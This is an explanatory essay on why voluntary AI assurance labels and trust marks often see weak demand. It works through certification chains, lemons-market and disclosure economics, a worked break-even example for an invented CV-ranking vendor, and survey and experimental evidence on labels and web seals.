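# Why voluntary AI assurance labels and trust marks often fail to find demand

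## What AI assurance labels are and who has to want them

AI assurance is evidence from checks that a claim about an AI system or the organisation behind it is true. A bank might want such evidence before it lets software decide on loans. Few customers will read an auditor's report, so many of the bodies that do the checks also issue a certificate, a formal statement that a system, company or person meets a set standard. A trust mark, such as a logo or seal, shows the public that the certificate exists. Most of these schemes are voluntary, so they depend on companies choosing to apply and on somebody taking notice of the result.

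Judging by opinion polls, demand should be high. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 83% of respondents said safeguards such as monitoring, human oversight and outside assurance would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in the United States in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who would leave it to each company. In a June 2026 poll reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of 1,690 US adults supported compulsory third-party review of the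 most powerful systems.

People who try to build certification schemes report weak demand. RAND Europe reviewed voluntary AI labels and codes of conduct in 2022 and found that many had "yet to gain widespread acceptance and use". In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics, auditors and technology companies named a "limited demand signal in the marketplace" as one of the gaps holding the field back. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that demand for AI assurance and its supply were both below their potential. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (January 2026) said certification still needed a clear signal from governments and large buyers to move beyond pilots.

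The pollsters' questions explain part of the contradiction, because nobody had to pay for anything. Verasight asked about *requiring* review, so a "yes" is support for a law and only weak evidence about whether the same person would pick a product for its label. In the Melbourne survey, assurance by an independent third party came last of eight safeguards, at 74%, while the right to opt out of data use came first, at 86%. DSIT also ran focus groups with 35 members of the public, who said they judged technology by shortcuts: a familiar brand, word of mouth, or a certificate or kitemark. A label therefore competes with a well-known company name, which buyers can check without effort.

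### From the standard to the person who relies on it

Larkfield, an invented company, sells software that reads CVs and ranks job candidates. A hospital group is thinking of buying the software, but its managers worry that the tool might mark down women or older candidates, and they cannot test it themselves.

For a certificate to help them, somebody must first write a standard, the text that says what Larkfield has to do. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is the best-known publisher of standards, but it does not certify anyone and refers companies to outside certifiers. Larkfield would have plenty of texts to choose from. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group pointed to a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for "ethical AI" and warned that purchasers cannot compare certifications without an agreed set of objectives behind them.

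Larkfield then applies to a certifier, gathers its records and usually pays the bill. The certifier's auditors read documents, question staff and may run tests. They issue the certificate if they find that Larkfield meets the standard.

The hospital can't tell whether the certifier is competent any more than it can tell whether the software is fair, so an accreditation body checks the certifier. In the UK that body is UKAS, whose work on AI shows how slowly accreditation can develop. In September 2025, almost two years after the relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out, UKAS was still developing accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems. Its assessors were watching certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to approval and 12 more had applications in progress. A single international authority sits above the national bodies, having replaced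 two older ones on 1 January 2026. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures describes the authority's remit in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

The last party is the relying party, meaning whoever acts on the certificate. Here that is the hospital, but it could also be Larkfield's insurer, an investor, or a court hearing a complaint from a rejected candidate.

Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021). PECB, which certifies individuals, warns its customers in *ISO, Conformity, Certification, and Accreditation explained* that generally nothing stops an unaccredited body from offering certification, although fewer people will recognise the result. So a start-up could write its own criteria, judge Larkfield against them and sell it a badge. The work behind the badge might be excellent,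 but the hospital would have no easy way to know.

### What a certificate can be about

Suppose Larkfield now displays a seal on its website. What the hospital can learn from it depends on what the certifier examined. The four main possibilities are the product, the organisation's processes, a person, and a specific claim.

A product certificate would cover the ranking tool itself. BBB National Programs, a US body that administers industry certifications, has a protocol for AI used in hiring and recruiting, according to *Market Development* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Product certificates come closest to covering what the hospital wants to know, but they go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models. A certificate for the version on sale in March may be of little use in judging the version running in September.

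Certification of an organisation's processes covers how Larkfield runs its AI work, such as who approves a new model, how staff record complaints and what happens after an error. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international standard of this type. Good processes presumably make good products more likely, but do not guarantee them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that an assessor should look at both process and outcome, since each is an incomplete signal of quality. Certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021 and certifiers of products under ISO/IEC 17065, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute group observed that people often mistake a management-system certificate for a product one. A hospital manager who makes this mistake will believe that someone tested the ranking tool for bias, when the auditors reviewed the company's procedures.

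Certificates for people attest to their knowledge and skill. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites the example of certifications for data scientists developed by the Alliance for Data Science Professionals. If Larkfield's chief data scientist holds one, the hospital learns more about her abilities than about the software.

Finally, an outsider can check a developer's specific claim about safety or performance, for example that Larkfield's tool ranks equally qualified men and women alike. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells roughly this kind of service. According to the UK government, BSI examines algorithms, models and datasets to verify independently that an AI system performs as intended. Outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI also belong in this category. Specialists tend to call this verification and keep "certification"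 for the other three, but buyers use the result in the same way. Its weakness is that the developer usually picks the claim, so Larkfield could invite a check on gender and stay silent about age.

### Why a buyer would need any of this

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows much more than the other about what is being sold. Larkfield has its test results, error logs and complaint records, while the hospital has only a sales demonstration to judge by. A careless competitor can give an equally good demonstration and make the same claims about fairness in its brochure, so it makes sense for the hospital to discount what both vendors say. If it does, Larkfield earns nothing extra for being careful.

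Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that this describes the whole AI market. Their clearest evidence is about investors, who have money at stake and might be expected to do better than a hospital. Of the 56 venture-capital investors who answered a survey in 2026, 73% expected firms that take responsible AI more seriously to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise in it, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and it is easy to agree that responsible AI is good for business, but the gap between that belief and investors' self-rated ability to assess the risks is wide.

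Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that Larkfield could simply publish everything. A vendor that documents its tool's faults gives regulators, competitors and claimants' lawyers a list of weaknesses, while a rival that stays quiet avoids that exposure. The hospital also cannot verify what Larkfield discloses. A certifier could address both problems by examining the confidential material and reporting only a conclusion, but it would need access. DSIT found that outside assurance firms struggle to produce suitable tools without access to the models, and AI developers, who already have that access, were the largest group of assurance suppliers in the UK.

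### Two separate demands

A certification scheme needs Larkfield to want a certificate and the hospital to be willing to act on it, but normally only one side pays.

Applicants pay fees, their staff spend time on records, and the product may have to wait. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, a long-established security certification for IT products. According to the survey, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not seek certification because of the cost. Larkfield will still apply for a label if it expects more sales, fewer questionnaires from customers or protection for its reputation.

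A relying party has to make a different decision because of the label. The hospital relies on the certificate if it shortlists only certified vendors, pays more for a certified tool, or drops a check it would otherwise have made. A manager who finds the certificate reassuring but still buys the cheapest tool has not relied on it in a way that helps Larkfield recover its fee.

Larkfield will not apply for a certificate until buyers ask for one, which they will not do while hardly any vendor has one. Certifiers also have reason to wait, since they must design a scheme and train auditors before they collect any fees. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group says that none of these parties invests without a reasonable signal that demand will bring them some return.

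Applicant demand is the easier of the two to measure. One can count certificates, ideally as a share of the companies that could hold one. NTIA gives such counts for two environmental labels. Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, has about 1,700 manufacturers as partners, and LEED, a green-building certificate, has more than 185,000 projects. Renewals are probably more informative than first certificates, because a company that renews has had time to see what the certificate brought in.

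Researchers can also look for evidence of reliance by counting the tenders that ask for a certificate and checking whether bidders lose marks without it. They can test whether certified products sell better or fetch a higher price, though well-run companies might both seek certificates and sell more for unrelated reasons. Energy Star can give buyers a figure for the benefit, since the programme itself estimates that a typical household choosing its products saves about $450 on energy bills. The hospital would get no such figure from an AI label, because it would never know whether the certificate had spared it a discrimination claim.

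Figures for the whole assurance industry are a poor substitute for either measure. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and generated £1.01 billion of value, but it found no fully active certification schemes for AI assurance there at the time. Companies were evidently buying advice, training and testing tools, which they can do without wanting a certificate.

The same caution applies to the most optimistic recent account, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK. It called demand "real and growing" and said that investors want assurance evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. On this view, the shortage is of qualified people to do the work. That may well be right for defence, finance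 and health, where customers are used to asking for proof. But techUK represents companies that sell assurance as well as companies that buy it, and it gave no count of tenders or certificates. An investor who asks for "assurance evidence" might also accept a test report without a label.

### What would count as failure

A scheme can fail because few companies hold its certificate, but how few is too few depends on how many could hold it. Three holders would be a poor result among the thousands of firms that sell business software, but close to full coverage among the handful that build the most capable AI. RAND Europe listed several reasons for low uptake: the cost of assessment, the weak incentive to adopt voluntary schemes, and the confusing number of rival schemes. Buyers' indifference explains only part of this.

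A scheme can also have many certificate holders but nobody who relies on the certificates. Companies may get one because it is cheap, because a competitor has it, or because it helps them put their own procedures in order, while the hospital keeps sending out the same long questionnaire. Papakonstantinou and colleagues suspect that AI instruments in general tend to follow this pattern. They scored ten of them, from international principles to corporate toolkits, and gave six no credit for producing a signal the market can use. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark aimed at consumers, scored "strong". The researchers want to see a new certification built, and they based their scores on published documents, not on buyers' behaviour, so the scores are better read as a hypothesis than as a measurement of reliance.

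The worst outcome is a mark that people rely on but that means little. Certificate and tender numbers would both look good, and the hospital might drop its own checks because Larkfield has the seal. This is plausible because a certifier can carefully apply a bad test. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics that could lead to harm. To detect such a mark, someone has to compare certified and uncertified products on later complaints, errors and harm to the people the software judges. Those records are scarce for an ordinary product such as Larkfield's. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures like the one aviation has had for decades.

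## When a certificate is worth its cost

Larkfield should buy a certificate if the extra business would be worth more than the certificate costs, and the hospital should look for one if it would make a worse choice without it. Both decisions depend on what buyers do when they cannot judge quality. The standard account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars to show that bad products can drive good ones off the market.

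*Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives a numerical example. Buyers would pay $2,000 for a good used car and $1,000 for a lemon, a car that keeps breaking down. Owners would sell a good car for $1,600 and a lemon for $800, so either sale could benefit both sides. But buyers can't tell the two apart, so they offer the average value. If 40% of the cars are lemons, the average is $1,600 and owners of good cars are just willing to sell. If half are lemons, the average is $1,500 and those owners keep their cars. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price drops to $1,000 or less.

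The problem can get worse when quality comes in many grades. In Akerlof's example, buyers value every car at 50% more than its owner does, yet nobody trades. This is because, at any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only half that price to their owners, and so three quarters of it to buyers.

AI software sells, so this market hasn't totally collapsed. Buyers can see whether a CV-ranking tool is fast, easy to use and cheap. The argument applies to qualities they can't see, such as whether the tool marks down older candidates. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, so Larkfield has little commercial reason to keep paying for bias tests.

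*A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) treats certification as something that sellers of above-average quality can do instead of leaving the market. In its examples, which concern workers and employers, certification "unravels from the top down", meaning that the best certify first and others follow.

### Why silence ought to look bad

Others follow because each disclosure lowers buyers' opinion of the sellers who have said nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes of apples. Sellers know how many apples are in a box and cannot lie about it, because the buyer can count them afterwards. If a seller promises at least six apples on the label, the buyer should assume there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the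 buyer should assume that a box with no label is empty.

Autor illustrates the process with paintings. Their owners value them at between $0 and $100,000, and buyers value each one at 50% more than its owner does. If appraisals are free and everyone who values their painting at $75,000 or more gets one, buyers will pay only $56,250 for a painting without an appraisal. Owners who value theirs above that now want appraisals too, which lowers the price of the rest to about $42,000. This continues until only the owner of a worthless painting has no reason to get an appraisal.

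Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If AI buyers behaved like this, one good vendor with a credible certificate could lead others to get certified in turn until nearly all had done so, without a law or a campaign to promote labels.

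### Where the argument fails for AI

In practice, sellers often don't disclose the quality of their products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research and lists the conditions for full disclosure: disclosure costs nothing, sellers know the quality of what they sell, quality runs along a single scale, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. The market for AI products falls short of all these conditions to some degree.

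Cost is the easiest cause of failure to quantify. If an appraisal costs $5,000 in Autor's example, owners who value their paintings at less than $10,000 don't get one, because the sale price would not cover both the fee and what the painting is worth to them, so the bottom tenth of the market goes unsold. With software, the fee may exclude good vendors as well as bad ones, since a small company with an excellent tool has few sales over which to spread it. In *Quality Signaling through Certification*, a study of agricultural seed markets, Auriol and Schilizzi (2003) concluded that the sunk cost of credible certification helps to concentrate a market among a few large sellers.

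Vendors also may not know how good their products are. Grossman's seller has counted the apples, but Larkfield may never have compared its rankings of older and younger candidates. If the hospital knows that many vendors haven't run such tests, it can't take silence as proof of a bad result, so a vendor with a bad result can stay silent without revealing it. A vendor can also choose not to find out. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to collect less information, and they give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results.

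Quality also has more than one dimension. A hospital might care most about fairness, while a retailer with thousands of applicants might care about speed. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, a firm may choose not to disclose its quality even if disclosure is free. This can be true even of a high-quality firm. Dranove and Jin explain that better information sometimes makes buyers more willing to switch, which starts a price war that the better firm would rather avoid.

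Milgrom's main result requires buyers to notice when a seller is holding something back. In his variant where the buyer can absorb only a few of the seller's facts, the seller reports the most favourable few. This closely resembles how companies present AI benchmarks. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) makes the comparison directly, noting that suppliers can advertise the tests their systems do well on and play down limitations, safety risks and poor performance on unfamiliar data. The buyer in Milgrom's variant is at least suspicious enough to assume that the missing results are no better than the worst one reported.

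Real buyers are often less suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers, who then had to act on what they knew. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A hospital that buys recruitment software every few years, and never learns which rejected candidates it should have hired, gets hardly any feedback. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospital patients make a similar mistake when they assume that their own doctors are above average.

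The fee is probably the smallest of these problems. A subsidy could cover it, but the hospital would still not know whether a vendor that discloses nothing has a bad result, no result, or no interest in certificates.

### When a label carries information

Even a buyer who notices a label has to decide how much to believe it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived the condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let T mean that a firm is trustworthy, U that it is untrustworthy, and S that it shows the seal. The buyer's belief after seeing the seal should be

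P(T|S) = P(S|T) × P(T) / [P(S|T) × P(T) + P(S|U) × P(U)]

The seal is good news only if P(T|S) is higher than P(T), the belief the buyer started with. Dividing both sides of that inequality by P(T) and multiplying out gives

P(S|T) > P(S|T) × P(T) + P(S|U) × P(U)

Since P(T) and P(U) add up to one, subtracting the first term on the right from both sides leaves P(S|T) × P(U) > P(S|U) × P(U), or simply

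P(S|T) > P(S|U)

A seal is worth its cost only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. This condition doesn't depend on how many firms hold the seal or how long the standard is.

Suppose the hospital thinks that 80 out of 100 vendors are trustworthy. If 60% of those and 30% of the other 20 hold a certificate, 48 of the 54 holders are trustworthy, so a certificate should raise the hospital's belief that a vendor is trustworthy from 80% to about 89%. If both groups hold it at the same rate, the hospital learns nothing from it. If the rates are reversed, only 24 of the 36 holders are trustworthy, and the certificate should lower the hospital's belief to about 67%.

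| Trustworthy firms with the label | Untrustworthy firms with the label | Belief in a firm with the label | Belief in a firm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 89% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 88% |

The bottom row shows the pattern Edelman found for the best-known web privacy seal of the 2000s. Economists call the cause adverse selection. If a label is easy to get, the firms that buyers would otherwise distrust have the most to gain from it.

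In theory a label like that should disappear, because buyers would learn to ignore it and firms would stop paying for it. Edelman gives two reasons it might survive. Some buyers learn slowly and keep judging the label by its early, more respectable holders. Others never learn, and if there are enough of them the label remains profitable. Many renewals therefore show that holders benefit from a certificate, but the benefit may be the trust of buyers who are mistaken about it.

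The same arithmetic shows why lacking a certificate does a vendor little harm while the scheme is young. Suppose a strict new certificate never goes to an untrustworthy vendor, but only 5% of trustworthy vendors have it so far. Of the 96 vendors without it, 76 are trustworthy, so the hospital's estimate that any one of them is trustworthy falls only from 80% to 79%. If 90% of trustworthy vendors held the certificate, that estimate would fall to 29%. The pressure on vendors that Grossman and Milgrom describe is therefore negligible at 5% adoption but real at 90%.

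### Whether the label changes the purchase

Stahl and Strausz (2017) note in *Certification and Market Transparency* that certification serves different purposes for sellers and buyers. Larkfield, the seller, wants to prove something it already believes, while the hospital, as the buyer, wants to avoid a mistake. Whether the label changes the hospital's decision depends on how serious a mistake would be.

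Suppose a trustworthy tool would bring the hospital a net gain of $100,000 and an untrustworthy one would cost it $300,000 in legal claims and bad hires. The hospital should then buy only if it is at least 75% sure the vendor is trustworthy. With the figures in the first row of the table, it should accept a vendor with the certificate (89%) and turn down one without (70%), so its decision depends on the certificate.

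If the loss from a bad tool were only $100,000, the hospital would need to be just 50% sure that a tool is good, and it could buy from either vendor. The certificate might still tip the choice between two otherwise equal tools, but a modest discount or a better interface could outweigh it. If the loss were $1 million, the hospital would need to be 91% sure, and even the vendor with the certificate would fall short. The hospital would have to run its own tests or do without the software. A moderately informative label is therefore most useful for purchases with moderate stakes, which justify some care but not a full investigation.

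There is some evidence that buyers pay for credible labels. *When Life Gives You AI* cites experiments in which products with verified quality sold at a sizeable premium when a credible third party vouched for them. But participants in such experiments are shown the label and don't have to find out whether the certifier is any good, which a purchasing manager must do before the label is worth anything to her.

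### What Larkfield has to gain

Suppose Larkfield bids for 200 contracts a year, makes a margin of $50,000 on each one it wins, and would spend $150,000 a year on the certificate, including staff time. To break even, it would have to win three more of those 200 contracts, which means raising its win rate by 1.5 percentage points, for example from 20% to 21.5%.

That sounds easy, but most buyers may not care at all. Assume that only buyers who ask for the certificate take any notice of it, and that not having it lowers Larkfield's chance with them by 20 points. To lose three sales in this way, Larkfield has to meet 15 such buyers a year, or 7.5% of the total. The general rule is that the share of buyers who ask must be at least

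cost of certificate / (bids × margin per sale × loss in win rate when a buyer asks)

A smaller vendor needs a larger share of its buyers to ask for the certificate. A start-up that bids for 20 contracts, with the same margin and certification cost as Larkfield, would need 75% of its buyers to ask. The required share falls in proportion to the cost, so if certification cost $50,000, Larkfield would need only 2.5% of buyers and the start-up 25%. But a certifier can't cut the price indefinitely, because a very cheap audit probably checks too little to stop untrustworthy firms from passing.

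### Two stable outcomes

The share of buyers who ask for a certificate depends on how many vendors have it. If only one vendor in 20 holds it, a hospital that requires it and invites ten bids has about a 60% chance that no bidder qualifies, so a sensible purchasing manager leaves the requirement out. If eight vendors in ten hold it, the requirement removes about two of the ten bidders and saves the manager's staff some checking.

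Vendors, in turn, respond to how many buyers ask for a certificate. If 5% ask, an uncertified Larkfield loses two sales, worth $100,000 in total. That is less than the $150,000 the certificate costs, so neither Larkfield nor competitors in the same position apply. Buyers then see few certificates, and even fewer ask for one. If 10% ask, Larkfield stands to lose four sales, worth $200,000, so it applies. As other vendors do the same, buyers take less risk by insisting on a certificate, and more of them ask for one.

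The market can thus settle where no buyer asks for a certificate and no seller gets one, or where every buyer asks and every seller is certified. Each outcome tends to last because neither Larkfield nor the hospital can gain by acting differently on its own. The tipping point between the two outcomes is 7.5%, so a scheme that attracts 6% of buyers can fade away even though one that attracts 9% would grow.

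This is why demand can be weak even when interest is sincere. Every manager might prefer a market with certificates and still be right not to move first. Milgrom noticed something similar in his sales model. In one possible equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. He dismissed this as unnatural because a buyer has no reason to ignore free, precise information. It seems quite natural with a new AI label, because the vendor has to pay for the information and the buyer has to spend time working out what it means.

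It isn't necessarily better for every vendor to certify. If untrustworthy vendors can get the certificate as easily as trustworthy ones, the label carries no information, and every vendor pays $150,000 a year just to avoid losing sales to the others. Even an accurate label can cost more than it is worth. Dranove and Jin cite a theoretical result that if cost is the only reason sellers don't disclose, a law requiring them all to do so is wasteful.

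### What shrinks the gain

Larkfield's calculation assumed a loss of 20 points with buyers who ask, but a strong brand reduces that loss. Akerlof counted brand names among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, partly because customers can retaliate against one bad product by refusing to buy others sold under the same name. If a well-known software company loses only five points with buyers who ask, 30% of buyers would have to ask before a certificate paid off. Labels should help unknown companies more. Dranove and Jin mention the conventional view that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports*, the American product-testing magazine, were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s. An independent certificate might do the same for an AI start-up, but start-ups find the fee hardest to recover, and the companies that can most easily afford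 it may benefit least.

Free trials and in-house testing also compete with certificates. Suppose a successful pilot leaves the hospital 95% sure of Larkfield. The certificate that raised its confidence from 80% to 89% would now raise it only from 95% to 97%. For qualities that show up in use, a month with the tool is likely to be better evidence than an audit of somebody else's installation. A guarantee can also partly replace a certificate, since Larkfield could promise a refund if the software fails. Grossman's analysis suggests that a warranty works well when the failure is easy to observe, as when a car breaks down.

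When a hospital uses an AI tool to rank job candidates, bias is much harder to observe than everyday performance. The hospital learns little about the candidates it turned away, so neither a trial nor a refund clause will reveal much. Auriol and Schilizzi studied this type of quality, which customers can't observe even after they buy, and saw certification as the solution because it gives buyers a way to look it up. The case for an AI certificate is therefore strongest for fairness, security and rare failures, and weak for everyday performance.

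Unfortunately, the lack of those qualities often hurts someone other than the buyer. When a ranking tool wrongly rejects a good candidate, the candidate loses a job, while the hospital just hires another applicant. The hospital in the earlier example would lose $300,000 from an untrustworthy tool. If $200,000 of that harm instead falls on rejected candidates who never find out or never sue, the hospital loses only $100,000. It then needs to be 50% sure that the tool is trustworthy, instead of 75%, so it can buy from a vendor without a certificate. That choice serves the hospital's interests. Candidates would want the manager to insist on the certificate, but they have no say in the purchase.

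A hospital that understood a certificate perfectly would still undervalue it, because it would be paying to protect other people. Better information about labels can't fix this cause of weak demand. The problem grows with the share of harm that outsiders bear, and is likely to be worst for accidents whose victims have no dealings with either the vendor or its customer. Liability can shift some of the loss back to the buyer or the vendor, but only if victims can discover and prove what happened.

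However, liability can also discourage certification, because an audit file can expose Larkfield to the same legal risk that Papakonstantinou and colleagues see in publishing a tool's faults. Suppose the file adds one percentage point to Larkfield's yearly chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit. That adds an expected cost of $50,000, which raises the cost of the certificate to $200,000 and the share of buyers who must ask for it from 7.5% to 10%. The extra cost is probably higher for a vendor that looks hard for faults than for one that gets a superficial audit. Unless the law gives Larkfield some credit for having looked, its lawyers have a reason to recommend a superficial audit or no audit at all.

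## AI trust labels in experiments and in the market

Larkfield's calculation depends on how many buyers would act differently if they saw a certificate. Researchers have mostly studied this by describing an AI system to members of the public, showing them a label and asking what they think, and people generally respond well. It is much harder to find out how many companies have bought an AI label, or whether it won them any customers.

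### What people say about labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) ran one of the earliest tests in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They interviewed 12 people in Switzerland and then surveyed 302, a sample that matched the Swiss census for age and gender. They excluded anyone who worked with AI. They used the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss consumer mark that Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored highly. The Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation that owns the label, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey but took no part in designing or analysing it.

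Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, loan approval or hiring) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then explained the label and asked for the same ratings for an AI that had earned it.

| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
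|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

These effects are conventionally considered small for low-stakes uses and medium for high-stakes uses (0.27 to 0.51 on Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations). People trusted labelled AI in high-stakes uses less than they trusted unlabelled AI in low-stakes uses.

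When asked to choose, 81% of respondents preferred to use an AI with a label and only 6% preferred one without, but the question made the label free and held everything else equal, so the result mostly shows that people don't mind labels. The change in their willingness to use an AI is a better guide to how much a label matters to them. That change was unusually large for hiring, where willingness rose from 36 to 64 points, although only 66 respondents had picked that use.

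The interviews suggest that people liked the label without fully understanding it. Eleven of the 12 interviewees thought the label's definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two thought the same of "fair user interaction". Some wanted accuracy figures for the AI, which the label didn't include, and worried that leaving them out could encourage blind trust. In the survey, 55% thought the label addressed their concerns about AI.

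A team based mainly in Lisbon has since run three larger or more tightly controlled experiments. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job through a fictional system called MyJob, which decides whom to invite for an interview. Some participants saw a label and others did not. All then rated MyJob's competence, its goodwill and their intention to use such systems, on scales from 1 to 7.

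In the first experiment, with 128 people recruited through social media, the label raised intention to use by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label raised it by 2.2 points and a label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. The more detailed label also produced more trust than the plain one, which goes against the common advice to keep labels simple.

The third experiment had the best sample, with 846 people, almost all in the UK, recruited to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. It also had the smallest effect. Average intention to use was 4.0 with the label and 3.4 without. Participants in the first two experiments had an average age of about 28, lived mostly in Germany and included many students, so their results are probably a poor guide to the general public.

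Scharowski and colleagues found that labels had larger effects for high-stakes uses, but de Almeida and colleagues found no difference between job or university applications and recommendations for music or TV series. De Almeida's team suggests that people may treat a label as a general sign of credibility and assume that the certifier has already accounted for the risk.

In the third experiment, participants rated an unlabelled system as less competent if they had first seen a labelled one. They gave it 3.9 for competence, compared with 4.2 among participants who had first seen another unlabelled system. Their intention to use it was also about 0.3 points lower, but ratings of its goodwill did not differ significantly. This is a mild version of the pressure that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, in which one seller's disclosure counts against sellers who do not disclose.

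However, the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a certification label, which vendors don't disclose on their websites. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, a customer who sees no label can't tell whether the product failed an audit or never had one.

### Why the experiments overstate demand

If an eight-point rise in willingness led to eight more sales for every 100 bids, Larkfield would win 16 more contracts a year and its certificate would pay for itself more than five times over. There are several reasons to doubt that survey answers turn into sales at near this rate.

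Participants paid nothing for the label, directly or through a higher price. MyJob had no brand, no price and no competitor with a better interface, so the label was one of the few facts they could use to judge it. A hospital choosing recruitment software could compare brands, prices and interfaces, see a demonstration and perhaps get a recommendation from another hospital.

The experimenters also made sure that people noticed the label, whereas buyers in the market may overlook it. In Lisbon, participants who saw the label also read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. In the Swiss survey, the same people rated the AI before and after hearing about the label, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

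Another problem is that the Lisbon participants imagined themselves as job applicants, who don't choose the hiring software. Their answers suggest that applicants might feel better about a hospital that uses a certified tool, which is useful if the hospital struggles to recruit. But Larkfield benefits only if the purchasing manager also cares how applicants feel.

Similar problems affect research on web seals, the badges online companies display to reassure customers about privacy or security. In *Why So Skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies leaned towards positive results because researchers chose well-known seals, introduced them favourably and didn't look for drawbacks. They cite a 2017 survey in which some consumers said a seal made them trust a website less.

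Lins and colleagues showed 757 Americans a website for a fictional cloud storage service with a fictional security seal. Most participants then read a magazine article about the seal. Different versions of the article described the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not.

Readers who learned that both the seal and its issuer were sound were significantly less suspicious than each of the other three groups, so criticism of either one was enough to raise suspicion. Readers rated the seal as equally unreliable whether the article criticised only the issuer or both. Those who doubted the seal or its issuer were also more likely to think that the storage company was trying to manipulate them.

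Everyone in the experiment saw the seal, so the results can't show whether a doubtful seal is worse than none. They do suggest that much of a label's value comes from its issuer's reputation, and a new AI label has hardly any reputation to draw on. Participants who failed to notice the seal had to look at that part of the website again. This was sensible for testing a theory about seals, but online companies can't make their customers do the same. Lins and colleagues put the usual cost of a web seal at between $2,500 and $75,000 a year, which is a lot for something that customers may overlook.

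### Seals that shoppers saw while spending money

Evidence from real purchases is more favourable to labels than this list of problems might suggest. In *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing*, Özpolat, Gao and colleagues (2013) analysed 9,098 visits to an online shop where a large seal provider had randomised which visitors saw its seal. They found strong evidence that the seal made visitors more likely to buy.

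*Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) reports similar experiments at 493 online retailers, covering more than 250,000 transactions. Seals helped small retailers more than large ones and influenced new shoppers more than experienced ones. Both findings fit the idea that a label partly replaces a reputation. Seals also had a larger effect on expensive orders, but only in the later stages of the purchase.

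A seal provider ran both sets of experiments and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but randomisation and real spending make them much better evidence of behaviour than any survey. It is less clear how far the results apply to AI. An online shopper is protecting her own money and card details, and she sees the seal while making a decision that takes minutes. A hospital buying recruitment software takes weeks or months and can question the vendor, and much of the harm from a biased tool falls on other people. The retail results probably apply best to cheap AI products that individuals buy online from companies they have never heard of.

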